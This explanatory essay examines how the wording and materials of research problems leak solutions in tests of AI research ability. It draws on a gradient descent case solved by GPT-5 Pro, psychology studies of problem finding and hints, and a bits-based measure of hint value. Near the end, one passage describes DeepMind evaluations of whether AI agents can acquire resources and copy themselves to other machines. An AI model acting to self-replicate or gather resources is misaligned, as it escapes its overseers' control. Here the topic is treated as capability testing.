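# How the framing of a problem gives away solutions in tests of AI research ability

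## What a research question can give away

Tests of AI research ability give an AI system a research problem and score its response. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text, often with extra software that lets it search the web, run code and work in many steps. Such tests now cover mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and AI research itself, and people treat the scores as evidence of how much scientific work a machine could do on its own. But a person chose and worded each question, picked the variables, decided what material to attach and settled what would count as an answer. Any of these decisions can give away part of the solution, and then the AI's score includes credit for work that a person did.

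### A question about gradient descent

A small recent result in mathematics shows how this happens. Gradient descent is the standard method for finding the lowest point of a function f, and most machine learning relies on some form of it. The method starts at a point x₀ and repeatedly moves against the gradient ∇f, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Each step is xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − η∇f(xₙ), where η is the step size. Classical theory deals with functions that are convex (bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between two points of the graph never dips below the graph) and L-smooth (the gradient changes at a rate of at most L). For these functions, any step size below 2/L brings the values f(x₀), f(x₁), f(x₂), … steadily down to the minimum.

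In *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) plotted those values against the number of steps, joined the points, and asked which step sizes make the resulting curve convex, meaning that no step makes more progress than the one before it. The answer has some practical interest because people tend to stop when progress levels off, and they would stop too early if the curve flattened and then dropped again. As far as Barzilai and Shamir knew, nobody had studied the question.

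The first version of their paper contained a proof that the curve is convex for every step size up to 1/L, and a counterexample showing that convexity can fail for every step size between 1.75/L and 2/L. In the counterexample, f(t) is t²/2 up to t = 1 and the straight line t − 1/2 after that, so L = 1. With a starting point of −1.8 and a step size of 1.8, the value falls from 1.62 to 0.94, and then to about 0.06. The 0.88 drop in the second step is larger than the 0.68 drop in the first, so the curve gets steeper and is not convex. Barzilai and Shamir listed the range between 1/L and 1.75/L among their open questions. The second version contained a proof that the curve is convex for every step size up to 1.75/L.

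### The work that comes before a proof

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) divides research into six stages: discovery (noticing phenomena and proposing conjectures), problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) divides the early part more finely, with separate abilities for finding an unknown worth the effort, turning it into a bounded and testable problem, and constructing the variables that express it. Five parts are enough for judging tests: choosing a question, formulating it, finding a framework for it, solving it and checking the solution.

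In the gradient descent case, Barzilai and Shamir chose to study the shape of the curve of f(xₙ) against n, while the field had mostly asked whether and how fast the method converges. They first noted that the curve can fail to be convex for non-convex functions, and that the values may even increase for convex functions with a kink, so they restricted the question to functions that are both convex and smooth. Their framework used the fact that the curve is convex exactly when the decreases f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₊₁) never grow, which turned a question about shape into an inequality about three consecutive points that they could try to prove.

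By that stage the question already met most of the conditions that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets for a useful one: it was unresolved, answerable in principle, connected to existing knowledge and specific enough to guide the work. Many tests begin at this stage. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) say in *First Proof* that they test only this last and best-specified stage. Most of the famous AI results of 2026 belong to it too. The latest major entries in Liu's timeline include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician L. Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude in November. Riemann had posed that problem in 1859.

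### Framing

Framing means everything that someone fixes before the solver starts. It has five components. The first is the choice of question. The second is its wording. "For which step sizes is the curve convex?" and "Show that large steps can spoil convexity" concern the same mathematics but leave the solver different amounts to find. The third is the representation, which is the problem's variables, notation and data format, such as writing everything in terms of η and L. The fourth is the help supplied, which includes attached papers, tools, starter code, lists of directions to try and easier practice problems. This help can decide the outcome, as when GPT-5 Pro found the symmetries of a black hole equation only after solving a simpler version. The fifth is the measure of success, which is whatever the grader will accept, for instance a larger bound with a valid proof.

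Yang and colleagues arrive at nearly the same list from the side of system design. They write an ordinary AI task as Q = (P, R, G, T, V): a problem, its representation, an objective, the available tools and an evaluator. Their P combines the choice of question with its wording, and they split the measure of success into an objective (G) and an evaluator (V). They conclude from the formula that search inside such a structure cannot repair the structure. If the representation omits the variable that matters, more search will not recover it, and an automated workflow can pursue a badly framed question very efficiently.

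A test can use open problems and still give away nearly all of the framing. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a set of 15 open scientific problems, gives the agent a published paper, its code and data, a direction for follow-up work from the paper's author, and the knowledge it needs to pursue that direction. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the agent has to actually solve the problem, but it does not have to notice that the direction is promising.

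The fact that someone has posed a problem can itself be informative. In competition mathematics every problem has a solution, as Liu points out, while a research problem comes with no such guarantee and may be out of reach of every known method. A researcher who gets stuck therefore has to keep asking whether to give up, whereas a contestant knows the problem can be solved.

### Leaks, memory and plain clarity

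Hint leakage occurs when the task text or its materials reveal part of the solution that the tester wants the solver to find. Contamination is a different fault, in which the model saw the task or its answer during training. The two need different remedies, because a new, unpublished problem avoids contamination but can still contain hints, and removing the hints from a well-known problem doesn't help if the model has memorized the solution.

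A question can avoid both faults and still give the information needed to answer it. FrontierScience, OpenAI's set of expert-level science questions, has separate rules for contamination and clarity. According to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), question writers had to write new problems to reduce contamination, and OpenAI released 160 questions while holding back the rest, more than 500, partly to detect contamination later. The short-answer questions also had to include every variable, unit and piece of information that the final answer uses, so that a correct answer is possible and a grader can recognize it.

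Whether a detail clarifies a question or leaks part of the solution depends on what the test is supposed to measure. In a test of proving ability, the phrase "for convex L-smooth functions" is a necessary condition, because leaving it out would make the question ambiguous or its answer false. But if the test is whether a model can formulate a good question, the same phrase gives away one of the main things that Barzilai and Shamir had to work out.

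### What GPT-5 Pro received

On August 20, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave the problem to the company's model GPT-5 Pro (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*). He attached the first version of the paper and asked, "Can you improve the condition on the step-size in Theorem 1?", adding that he wanted no extra assumptions. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds, the model returned a proof that the curve is convex for every step size up to 1.5/L, two thirds of the way from 1/L to 1.75/L.

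The proof is short. Write gₖ for the gradient at step k and Dₖ for the decrease that step k achieves. GPT-5 Pro bounded Dₖ from below and Dₖ₊₁ from above with standard inequalities for convex smooth functions, subtracted one from the other, and reached

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η) ‖gₖ₊₁ − gₖ‖².

If η is at most 1.5/L, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so the decreases never grow and the curve is convex. Bubeck checked the argument and found it correct. He estimated that some experts could have done the same in hours, but most would have needed a few days.

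The experiment guarded carefully against contamination. The paper was too recent for GPT-5's training data, Bubeck could find no trace of the question in earlier literature, and he read the model's reasoning to check that it had not searched the web and found the second version. But the framing still helped the model. The attachment supplied the question, the definitions, a proved bound to beat and a worked proof of it. It also included a counterexample that rules out anything above 1.75/L, a ceiling that GPT-5 Pro mentioned in its answer. The attachment even remarked that this counterexample causes no trouble at or below 1.75/L, which is a fair hint about the correct bound. It probably supplied some of the method too, since Bubeck describes the model's argument as a more canonical variant of the attached proof, whereas the human proof of 1.75/L depends on a clever weighting of several inequalities.

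Bubeck also knew that the request had a good answer. He chose this paper because its first version was suboptimal and the second had improved on it. A mathematician who read only the first version in March 2025 could not have known whether 1/L could be improved, and might have spent the week looking for a better counterexample.

Bubeck adds that internal OpenAI models, which could think for a few hours, derived the full 1.75/L from the question alone. This result is stronger, and the models had less help, since they had no upper limit to aim for and no proof to adapt. However, he doesn't mention checking whether the models had searched the web or seen the answer in training, and the second version of the paper was already public.

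### From an open invitation to a finished statement

Le and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, built a system of GPT-5 agents in which some search the literature and propose conjectures, one writes proofs and others look for mistakes. One run in effect tested a still more open wording, since the only goal they gave was "improve gradient descent in machine learning". The system first listed six "seed results". Five were the findings of Barzilai and Shamir's paper in its improved form, with the 1.75/L threshold at the top. The sixth, that no step size guarantees a convex curve once the gradients contain proportional errors, matches a theorem in Le (2025), *Convexity of Optimization Curves*, from two months before. The agents then formulated 14 conjectures, the tenth a rewording of the first, all about whether some sequence of values from a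 variant of the method is convex.

The system reported proofs of two of the 14 and refutations of three. Le and Liberti warn against taking any of these proofs as correct yet, and say that some contamination is possible. The warning about correctness is justified, because the theorem they print as the hardest of the five is false. It averages the values from ordinary gradient descent with those from a second method, and it allows any step size and any two starting points. If the second method starts at the minimum, it stays there, and the theorem then implies that the gradient descent curve is convex for every step size, which the counterexample above refutes. The framing gave away so little that the system had to choose and formulate a question, solve it and check the answer. It borrowed the question, and its checking did not catch the error in this theorem.

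The possible wordings of the problem form a series, with more of the work done at each line:

| Wording | What it discloses | Reported run |
|---|---|---|
| "Find something new about gradient descent" | The subject | None; the nearest is Le and Liberti's "improve gradient descent in machine learning" |
| "What shapes can the curve of values take?" | That the curve is worth studying | None |
| "For which step sizes is the curve convex?" | The property to look for, and that the step size decides it | Internal OpenAI models: 1.75/L |
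| "Improve the condition in Theorem 1", with the first version attached | A proved bound, its proof, the ceiling and the gap between them | GPT-5 Pro: 1.5/L |
| "Does 1.75/L suffice?" | The candidate answer | None |
| "Prove that 1.75/L suffices" | The answer, and that it is true | None |

The two OpenAI runs cannot show what effect the attached proof had, because the model and the thinking time changed along with the wording. The proof may have held GPT-5 Pro back by drawing it towards a method that stops at 1.5/L. The runs were also not a representative sample. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), the announcement of the paper, calls the cases curated illustrations and leaves it to scientists to define the questions and choose the methods.

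Both runs still give some evidence about whether a model can solve the problem, but none about whether it would have thought to ask if the curve was convex, because Barzilai and Shamir had already asked. The same reasoning should apply to harder problems and stronger models. It implies that a result measures only the work the framing left undone, a claim that evidence can support or undermine.

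## Problem finding and problem solving in creativity research

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they test people. In most experiments on human thinking, the experimenter supplies the problem, and few researchers have asked where problems come from. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*, searched four databases for titles published between 1950 and 2015 and found 16,848 on problem solving and 125 on problem finding. Problem finding means noticing, choosing and formulating a problem. Those 125 titles are the place to look for evidence on whether skill at solving problems also indicates skill at finding them.

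### Presented and discovered problems

Jacob Getzels, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1964 that problems differ in how much of the work is already done when the solver starts. He and Csikszentmihalyi set out the idea in a 1971 paper, reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014). They placed problems on a continuum according to how much of the problem is clear at the start, how much of the method is known, and how far people agree on what a good solution would be. At one end is the presented problem, where the solver has all of this and only needs to carry out the right steps. At the other end is the discovered problem, which nobody has formulated yet, so the solver has to identify it, find a method and work out what a satisfactory answer would look like.

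Many problems fall in between, because a problem can be clear in one respect and obscure in another. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement and an agreed standard of success, a valid proof, but went more than 160 years without a working method. An architect designing a house has a client and a brief but no agreed test for the best design. A doctoral student knows that a thesis needs a problem but usually has to find one. Getzels also recognized created problems, which do not exist until someone invents them. The education site edCircuit gives the example of Sudoku, which nobody was solving until Howard Garns devised it. Root-Bernstein, in *Problem Finding and Problem Invention*, similarly distinguishes between choosing the most important and tractable of many problems and seeing a problem where others see none.

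The idea predates Getzels's work. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in 1938 that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution", and that the solution may be only a matter of mathematical or experimental skill. The psychologist Max Wertheimer similarly wrote in 1945 that thinking also involves discovering problems and going into deeper questions. These remarks carry some weight, given who made them, but they are reflections on how good work gets done and do not show that finding and solving problems are separate abilities, or that someone can have one without the other.

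### Thirty-one art students

For their 1971 paper, Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels sought evidence by studying 31 men in the last two years of a leading art school, some of whom were already exhibiting their work or winning prizes. Each man came alone into a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, including grapes, a velvet hat, a glass prism, an old book and a gear shift. He arranged any he liked on a second table and then drew, with no time limit, until he thought the drawing was finished. An observer took notes and photographs throughout.

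This was only a partly discovered problem, because the psychologists had decided that the result would be a still life and had chosen the objects and drawing materials. But each student still had to decide what the picture would be, and 23 of the 31 said afterwards that the conditions differed little, if at all, from how they usually worked.

The researchers took three measurements before the student started to draw. They counted the objects he touched. They scored how unusual his chosen objects were, from 1 point for the book, the most popular choice, to 25.5 for the lens, the least popular. They also scored how closely he explored the objects, giving 1 point for just carrying them across, 2 for holding one up or feeling its weight and texture, 3 for experimenting with them (such as looking through the prism or folding the hat into new shapes), and 5 for doing both.

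Three more measurements covered the drawing itself. The researchers used photographs taken every six minutes to work out what share of the session had passed before the picture's final structure appeared. They also noted whether the student switched paper or medium or went back to rearrange the objects, and how far the drawing departed from the arrangement in front of him. For each stage, they then counted the measures on which he was above the group's median.

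Five well-known artists and critics, who did not know whose drawings they were looking at, rated each one for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value. The correlations with their combined ratings were as follows:

| Behavior | Originality | Overall value | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before drawing** | | | |
| Number of objects touched | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Unusualness of objects chosen | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
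| Exploration of objects | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Total | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| **While drawing** | | | |
| Late appearance of final structure | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Changes of medium or arrangement | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Departures from the arrangement | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Students who explored more before they drew tended to produce drawings that the judges found more original. The link between exploration and craftsmanship was weaker, and it was not statistically significant for the total score. This fits the idea that finding a good problem and executing it well are partly separate.

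With only 31 students, the correlations are imprecise. A correlation of 0.54, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.75. Two of the measures also overlap with the originality ratings they are supposed to predict. A student who picks the lens, which hardly anyone else picked, scores higher for choosing an unusual object, and the judges can see that object in the drawing. Departures from the arrangement have the same problem, because they include adding things that were not there. The counts of touching and exploring are better evidence, because the judges could not see that behavior in the finished drawing. Those counts still correlate with originality at 0.52 and 0.58.

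The three ratings were hard to separate. Originality and overall value correlated at 0.90. When Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels removed the overlap statistically, the correlation between the total before drawing and originality rose to 0.67, while the correlation with craftsmanship fell to −0.24. But the same calculation produced −0.50 for overall value, which they thought might be little more than error in the ratings. The 0.67 therefore doesn't deserve much confidence either. They also warned against concluding that touching many objects causes originality.

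### What became of the students

Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes how Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museum collections. Those who had explored more in art school were much more successful. Of the 11 with the lowest problem-finding scores, eight had left art altogether.

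If the figures are right, about an hour of behavior in a studio predicted something about the next five years of a career. But Sawyer's article is a popular retelling, and it gives the drawing task a one-hour limit, while the 1971 paper explicitly says there was none. It also leaves out how many of the other 16 had left art, which makes the eight hard to interpret.

The later careers did not all fit the pattern. Some of the artists who had seemed most creative gave up art for ordinary jobs, while others who seemed to lack the right personal qualities kept going and eventually won recognition. Cases like these helped persuade Csikszentmihalyi that creativity depends on the field as well as on a person's mind. The field is his term for the small group of experts who decide which new work is worth keeping.

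### Later studies

Not all attempts to repeat the art school result have succeeded. Abdulla reports that Bouchard and Drauden used a similar method in 1976 and found a negative relationship between problem formulation and problem solving, where Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels had found a positive one. Bouchard and Drauden also found differences between men and women on some of the measures, which an all-male sample could not have shown.

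Michael Mumford, Roni Reiter-Palmon and their colleagues study problem construction, the process by which a person gives structure to an ill-defined problem before trying to solve it. In a typical task, people are given a messy situation at work or at home and restate the problem in as many ways as they can. People who do this well tend to produce better and more original solutions. In some experiments, the researchers told one group to spend time on the problem before proposing anything, and that group's solutions improved as well. Such experiments can show that working on the problem affects the solutions, which the art school study could not do because it only found a correlation between exploration and originality.

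The best overall estimate comes from Abdulla's meta-analysis, which pooled 40 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32). Abdulla calls this moderate. Problem finding therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in measured creativity, compared with 29% for originality in the art school study. Small early studies often overstate effects, and the art school study probably did. The pooled estimate is still clearly above zero, so the idea doesn't rest only on the 31 people in that study.

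Part of the trouble may be that researchers use one name for several activities. Abdulla and Cramond (2018), in *The creative problem finding hierarchy*, separate five processes by how well defined the problem is and how much a person has to generate and evaluate ideas. Someone who restates a problem about a difficult coworker is doing something quite different from a scientist who notices a question missing from the literature. But the label seems to matter little, since Abdulla found that studies using different terms reached similar results.

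### Does the result depend on art?

Art may be a special case because a still life has no correct answer, so much of the work is exploring the objects and deciding what to draw. A mathematician's conjecture, by contrast, can be original and still be wrong. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels acknowledged that their study could not show whether the relationship holds in mathematics or the sciences. The later work extends it well beyond drawing, but Abdulla found that its size varies with the domain of the problem. An estimate from a drawing task therefore can't be applied directly to machine learning research.

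The other obvious weakness is that the result depends on the judges' taste. The five judges agreed only modestly. The reliability of a single judge's originality rating was 0.31, and that of the five combined was 0.69. One judge equated originality and aesthetic value with "honesty" and "naivete". The follow-up measured professional success instead, but that also reflects taste, in this case the taste of galleries and museums. Csikszentmihalyi largely accepts the point. In the 1971 paper, he and Getzels say that a habit of exploration may lead to success only in a culture that rewards originality, and that for much of history people have probably seen originality as a hindrance.

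Research has the same problem, though in a milder form. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid without relying on taste, and a test of proving ability can use that check, but no equivalent check exists for whether a question was worth asking. A test of problem finding has to rely on expert opinion or wait to see what comes of the question, and both methods bring in the field's preferences.

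### Simon's objection

Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist who was one of the founders of AI, thought the distinction between problem finding and problem solving was overdrawn, because he saw finding a problem as a kind of problem solving. He and Allen Newell had treated creativity as problem solving since at least *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (Newell and Simon, 1959), but he made his fullest arguments later.

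*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) begins with the kind of problem a computer could handle. The General Problem Solver, a program Simon had developed with Newell, needed five things before it could start: a description of the goal or a test for it, terms for describing the possible states of the problem, operators for moving from one state to another, tests for the differences between states, and a table showing which operators reduce which differences. A person had to supply all five, which shows how much work framing a problem can involve.

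Simon then argued that no real boundary separates such problems from ill-structured ones. Choosing a single chess move looks well structured, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem. An architect designing an original house starts with no definite test of success and no list of permitted materials or shapes. Yet Simon thought the architect's work has much in common with solving a puzzle, and that AI would need no new kind of process to do it. Reed (2015), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, returned to the claim after four decades of research and still found the contrast between puzzles and design problems useful.

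Simon also disputed the claim that the real work is over once someone has given a problem its structure. If that were true, he argued, a person who received a series of similar tasks would find only the first one difficult, because the structure would carry over to the rest. But he granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

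Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, extended the argument to science, using his own career as the example. As a student in 1935, he studied the administration of public recreation in Milwaukee, a topic that came from his professor's research. Two parts of the city's organization were competing for money, one to maintain playgrounds and the other to pay activity leaders. Economics had taught him that officials should divide the money so that the last dollar brought the same return in either use. He saw no sign that anyone thought this way, and he could not see how they could have, since nobody knew how to compare the two benefits. This led him to ask how people decide when they cannot meet the conditions economists assume. He worked on that question for the next 52 years, and it led to his theory of bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited knowledge and computing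 power look for solutions that are good enough.

On this account, a discovered problem can grow out of a presented one when an observation conflicts with an expectation and the researcher searches for an explanation. Simon saw nothing mysterious in any part of this process. KEKADA, a program he had written with Deepak Kulkarni, already searched for explanations when results conflicted with its expectations. But Simon admitted that they had not worked out what to add to it to simulate the discovery of bounded rationality.

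Csikszentmihalyi replied in 1988 that Simon's programs started too late in the process. BACON, which rediscovered laws such as Kepler's third law of planetary motion, worked on data that its programmers had selected because they already knew it contained a regularity. They had also given the program the means to describe one. Csikszentmihalyi argued that a reasonably bright high school student with the same material could eventually find the law too, and that no one would call the student creative for it. According to the design researcher Liu (1996), Simon and his colleagues had conceded much earlier that their programs depended on people for significant problems. They added that one program, the Logic Theorist, could conjecture new theorems while working backwards from the one it was trying to prove, though these were steps towards a goal that a person had set.

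Simon makes the stronger case that finding a problem requires no special faculty. His Milwaukee story plausibly explains how ordinary knowledge and surprise can produce an important question, and some AI agents now choose their own questions. But Csikszentmihalyi's complaint about BACON concerns what its success was evidence of, so it holds even if Simon was right about the kind of process involved in finding problems.

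### What this means for tests

If Simon is right, a system that solves difficult presented problems already has the general kind of machinery that problem finding needs, so a high score should make people more confident that it can find problems too. It is unclear how much more confident they should be, because two tasks can use the same processes and still differ enormously in difficulty. Simon's group found that average solution times differed by as much as 16 to 1 between versions of one puzzle that had the same underlying structure but different descriptions. A search for a good research question covers a far larger space than most puzzles do, and there is usually no definite test of whether it has succeeded. And if structuring a problem takes up much of the effort, as Simon said, a test that starts with a structured problem leaves much of the work unmeasured.

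If finding problems and solving them take different abilities, a system could score very well on presented problems and still be poor at finding its own. Csikszentmihalyi suspected that this happens with people. He wrote that brilliant students enter graduate school after 17 years of training in solving problems, and few of them ever manage to isolate an important new one. He suggested that finding and solving might even call for opposite habits of mind, though he admitted there was little hard evidence. If so, making presented problems harder would not test problem finding, and testers would have to measure it separately.

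Patricia Arlin took an intermediate position in the 1970s, proposing that people need mature problem-solving ability before they can find problems well, but that this ability is not enough. If so, a low score on presented problems would be strong evidence that a solver cannot find problems well, but a high score would not show that the solver can. Arlin's data supported the idea, but Abdulla notes that Cropper, Meck and Ash repeated the study in 1977 and found no relationship.

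Whether or not Simon is right, the literature supports treating a score on presented problems as incomplete evidence about work on discovered ones. The studies of people can't settle how much weight to give a high score, because most of them compare problem finding with creativity, and few measure how well the same people find problems and solve ones that someone else has set. Even a reliable estimate for people might not apply to AI systems, since developers can train a model heavily on problems with checkable answers and give it little practice at choosing questions.

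## Measuring what a hint is worth

An experimenter can measure how much a hint helps by giving the same problem to two groups of solvers, giving the hint to only one group, and comparing how many in each group succeed. Psychologists have run experiments like this for decades, although most studies of problem finding compare people with one another instead. The design also works on AI systems.

### Hints in the laboratory

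In a 1931 experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked 61 people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People could use anything in the room, and after each solution Maier asked for a different one. He was most interested in one solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other. About 39% of people thought of this on their own. When someone got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident so that it swung, and he gave a more direct hint if that failed. Another 38% found the solution after a hint, and 23% never did.

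Gick and Holyoak (1980) point out in *Analogical Problem Solving* that people rarely reported being aware of using the swinging cord unless they had reached the solution in separate stages. Asking solvers what helped them is therefore a poor way to measure help. Maier also gave hints only to people who were already stuck and did not compare them with similar people who kept working without one, so some of the 38% might have succeeded anyway with more time.

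Gick and Holyoak used comparison groups. In their problem, taken from the psychologist Karl Duncker, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumor with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumor also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads to it would be set off by a large force but not by a small group, so he divides his army and sends each group down a different road to arrive at the same time.

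| What the students had | Students | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story in front of them, with instructions to use it | 47 | 76% |
| A story with the same solution but a less similar problem, with instructions to use it | 45 | 49% |
| The story memorized among three, with no mention that it might help | 15 | 20% |
| The story memorized among three, with a sentence saying that one of them might help | 12 | 92% |

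The last two rows are the most informative. Gick and Holyoak assigned those 27 students to the two groups at random, and both groups remembered the story equally well. The groups differed only in whether they received a one-sentence hint, which did not name the story or explain its connection to the problem. Of the 15 students who did not receive the hint, 12 said it had never occurred to them to use the stories. In a further experiment, 37 students memorized the fortress story alone. 43% solved the problem before anyone told them to use the story, and the total rose to 76% afterwards. Ten others memorized an irrelevant story between two attempts at the problem, and none of them solved it after the break, so the extra time alone did not seem to help.

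Later work supports the result. According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people in the experiments succeeded with no story, 30% succeeded with a dissimilar story, and roughly another 50% succeeded after the hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found a significant benefit. According to Novick and Holyoak (1991), researchers have often compared people with and without a hint to study how solvers retrieve what they already know.

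Having the right information is therefore different from knowing that it matters, and an attached document usually helps with both. When Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of the gradient descent paper, the model did not have to work out which of the many optimization papers was relevant.

Students given the fortress story also proposed fewer solutions other than the target one, an average of 1.17 compared with 2.12 for students with no story. Among students without a story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, but only 2% of those with the story did. A hint can raise the success rate on the expected answer while making other answers less likely, and a test that scores only the expected answer won't detect the drop in other answers.

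### Help that does not look like a hint

The way an experimenter lays out a problem can help as much as an explicit clue. *AHA!* (Kaplan, 1988) compared a computer model of problem solving with human results on another of Duncker's puzzles. People were given a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and had to attach the candle to a wall so that it would burn normally. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it. Everyone solved the puzzle when the tacks were lying beside the box, compared with 42.9% when the tacks were in it.

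Labels had a similar effect. In an experiment by Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg that Kaplan also used, people saw a picture of the same objects with the tacks in the box. With no labels, 85% solved the puzzle. With a label on every item, including the box, 100% did, and with only the label "TACKS", 77.1% did. The "TACKS" label was accurate, but it seems to have encouraged people to see the box and its contents as a single thing.

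Kaplan and Simon found a comparable effect with the mutilated checkerboard, in experiments published in 1990. The board is missing two diagonally opposite corners, and the question is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. They can't, because each domino covers one square of each color, and the missing corners are the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Kaplan and Simon gave people a grid that was blank, colored, or labeled in alternate squares with either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". People with the bread-and-butter board solved the problem about twice as fast as those with the blank grid, and they needed fewer hints. The puzzle was the same on all four boards, but the odd pair of words made it easier to notice that every domino covers one square of each kind.

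### Counting in bits

To compare hints, it helps to have a common unit. Suppose a solver succeeds with probability p₀ without a hint and p₁ with it. The hint is then worth

log₂(p₁/p₀) bits.

Each bit is one doubling of the success rate. A hint that raises the rate from 1/64 to 1/2 multiplies it by 32, which is five doublings, so it is worth 5 bits. For a solver who guesses at random among 64 equally likely answers, a hint that rules out half of them is worth 1 bit, and a hint that leaves only two is worth 5 bits.

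A hint that raises the chance of solving a problem from 1/64 to 1/2 is worth 5 bits, while one that raises it from 1/2 to certainty is worth only 1 bit. Measuring in percentage points would hide this difference, because the first hint adds about 48 points and the second adds 50.

On this scale, the fortress story with instructions to use it was worth about 3.2 bits, since it raised the success rate from 8% to 76%. The single sentence about the memorized stories was worth 2.2 bits, and taking the tacks out of the box was worth 1.2. The "TACKS" label was worth about −0.1 because it lowered the success rate.

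These figures are rough. Three successes among 15 students are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 48%, so even if the 92% were exact, the sentence could be worth from about 1 bit to more than 4. Estimates for AI systems can be much more precise if a tester runs the same model hundreds of times.

A hint's value also depends on the solver. If p₀ is the solver's chance of success without the hint, the hint can be worth at most −log₂ p₀, which is its value when it makes success certain, so it is worth nothing to a solver who always succeeds without it. It can also be worth nothing to a weak solver who does not understand it. A value measured on one model may therefore be too high or too low for its successor.

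The values of hints measured separately also don't add up to their combined value. The radiation experiments show why, if we combine figures from different groups of students. Memorizing the story raised the solution rate from 8% to 20%, or 1.3 bits, and the sentence saying that one of the stories might help then raised it to 92%, or 2.2 bits, for a total of 3.5 bits. But that sentence would have been useless to someone who had not read the story. The values add up only when each hint is measured with the earlier ones already given, and a different order can divide the total differently. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports a similar case with 168 people, in which two hints had little effect separately but raised the solution rate significantly together.

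### Usable information

A hint helps with a proof because real solvers can search only a limited number of possibilities. The axioms and the theorem's statement already determine which proofs are valid, so a solver with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the hint. Shannon's information theory, where the bit comes from, does not account for limits on computing power, so it does not by itself explain why the hint helps.

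In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes such limits into account, which they called usable information. It starts from a family V of predictors that someone could actually run. The surprise of an answer is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave it, so a confident correct prediction has low surprise. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in V can reach after seeing X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information in X is the difference:

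I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's measure of the information X carries about Y. An encrypted solution can be worth nothing when V contains only limited predictors, even though it determines the answer.

In 2022, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues added a version for single cases, which measures how much seeing a particular input reduces the surprise of a particular answer. The simple formula for hints has the same form. If the solver has the task text in both conditions, and its success rate stands for the probability it gives to a correct answer, the hint reduces surprise by −log₂ p₀ + log₂ p₁ = log₂(p₁/p₀).

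Under the general form, a hint's value over a set of problems is the average of its values on each one. Suppose a hint raises the success rate on one problem from 1/64 to 1/2 and leaves another at 1/2. It is worth 5 bits on the first problem and 0 on the second, an average of 2.5 bits. But a tester who averages the success rates first gets a rise from about 26% to 50%, which makes the hint appear to be worth slightly less than 1 bit. An overall benchmark score can therefore hide the fact that a hint gives away most of one problem.

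### When the solver never succeeds alone

The formula is undefined when p₀ is zero. In practice, a tester sees only a run of failures. If an agent fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate is probably below 3%, so a hint that raises it to 1/2 is probably worth at least about 4 bits. The hint could be worth far more, because 100 failures are also consistent with a p₀ much closer to zero.

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured in bits how much help AI agents needed on tests of whether they could acquire resources and copy themselves to other machines. When an agent reaches a difficult step in a task, it produces several possible next actions, and a human expert picks the most promising. Picking one of N actions supplies up to log₂ N bits of help, so a choice from eight supplies up to 3 bits. The sum over all steps gives an estimate of how much help the agent needed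 and, roughly, how often it would succeed alone. An agent that needed 3 bits at each of four steps needed 12 in total, which suggests an unaided success rate of 1 in 2¹², or 1 in 4,096.

This count can exaggerate the help. If four of the eight actions would have worked, a random choice would succeed half the time, so the expert contributed 1 bit rather than 3. Axel Højmark and colleagues analyzed the method later in 2024 and found that it seriously underestimated how often agents succeed alone. The method is still useful for finding the step where an agent gets stuck, but its total is better treated as an upper estimate of the help than as a precise value.

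### Graded hints in the NanoGPT speedrun

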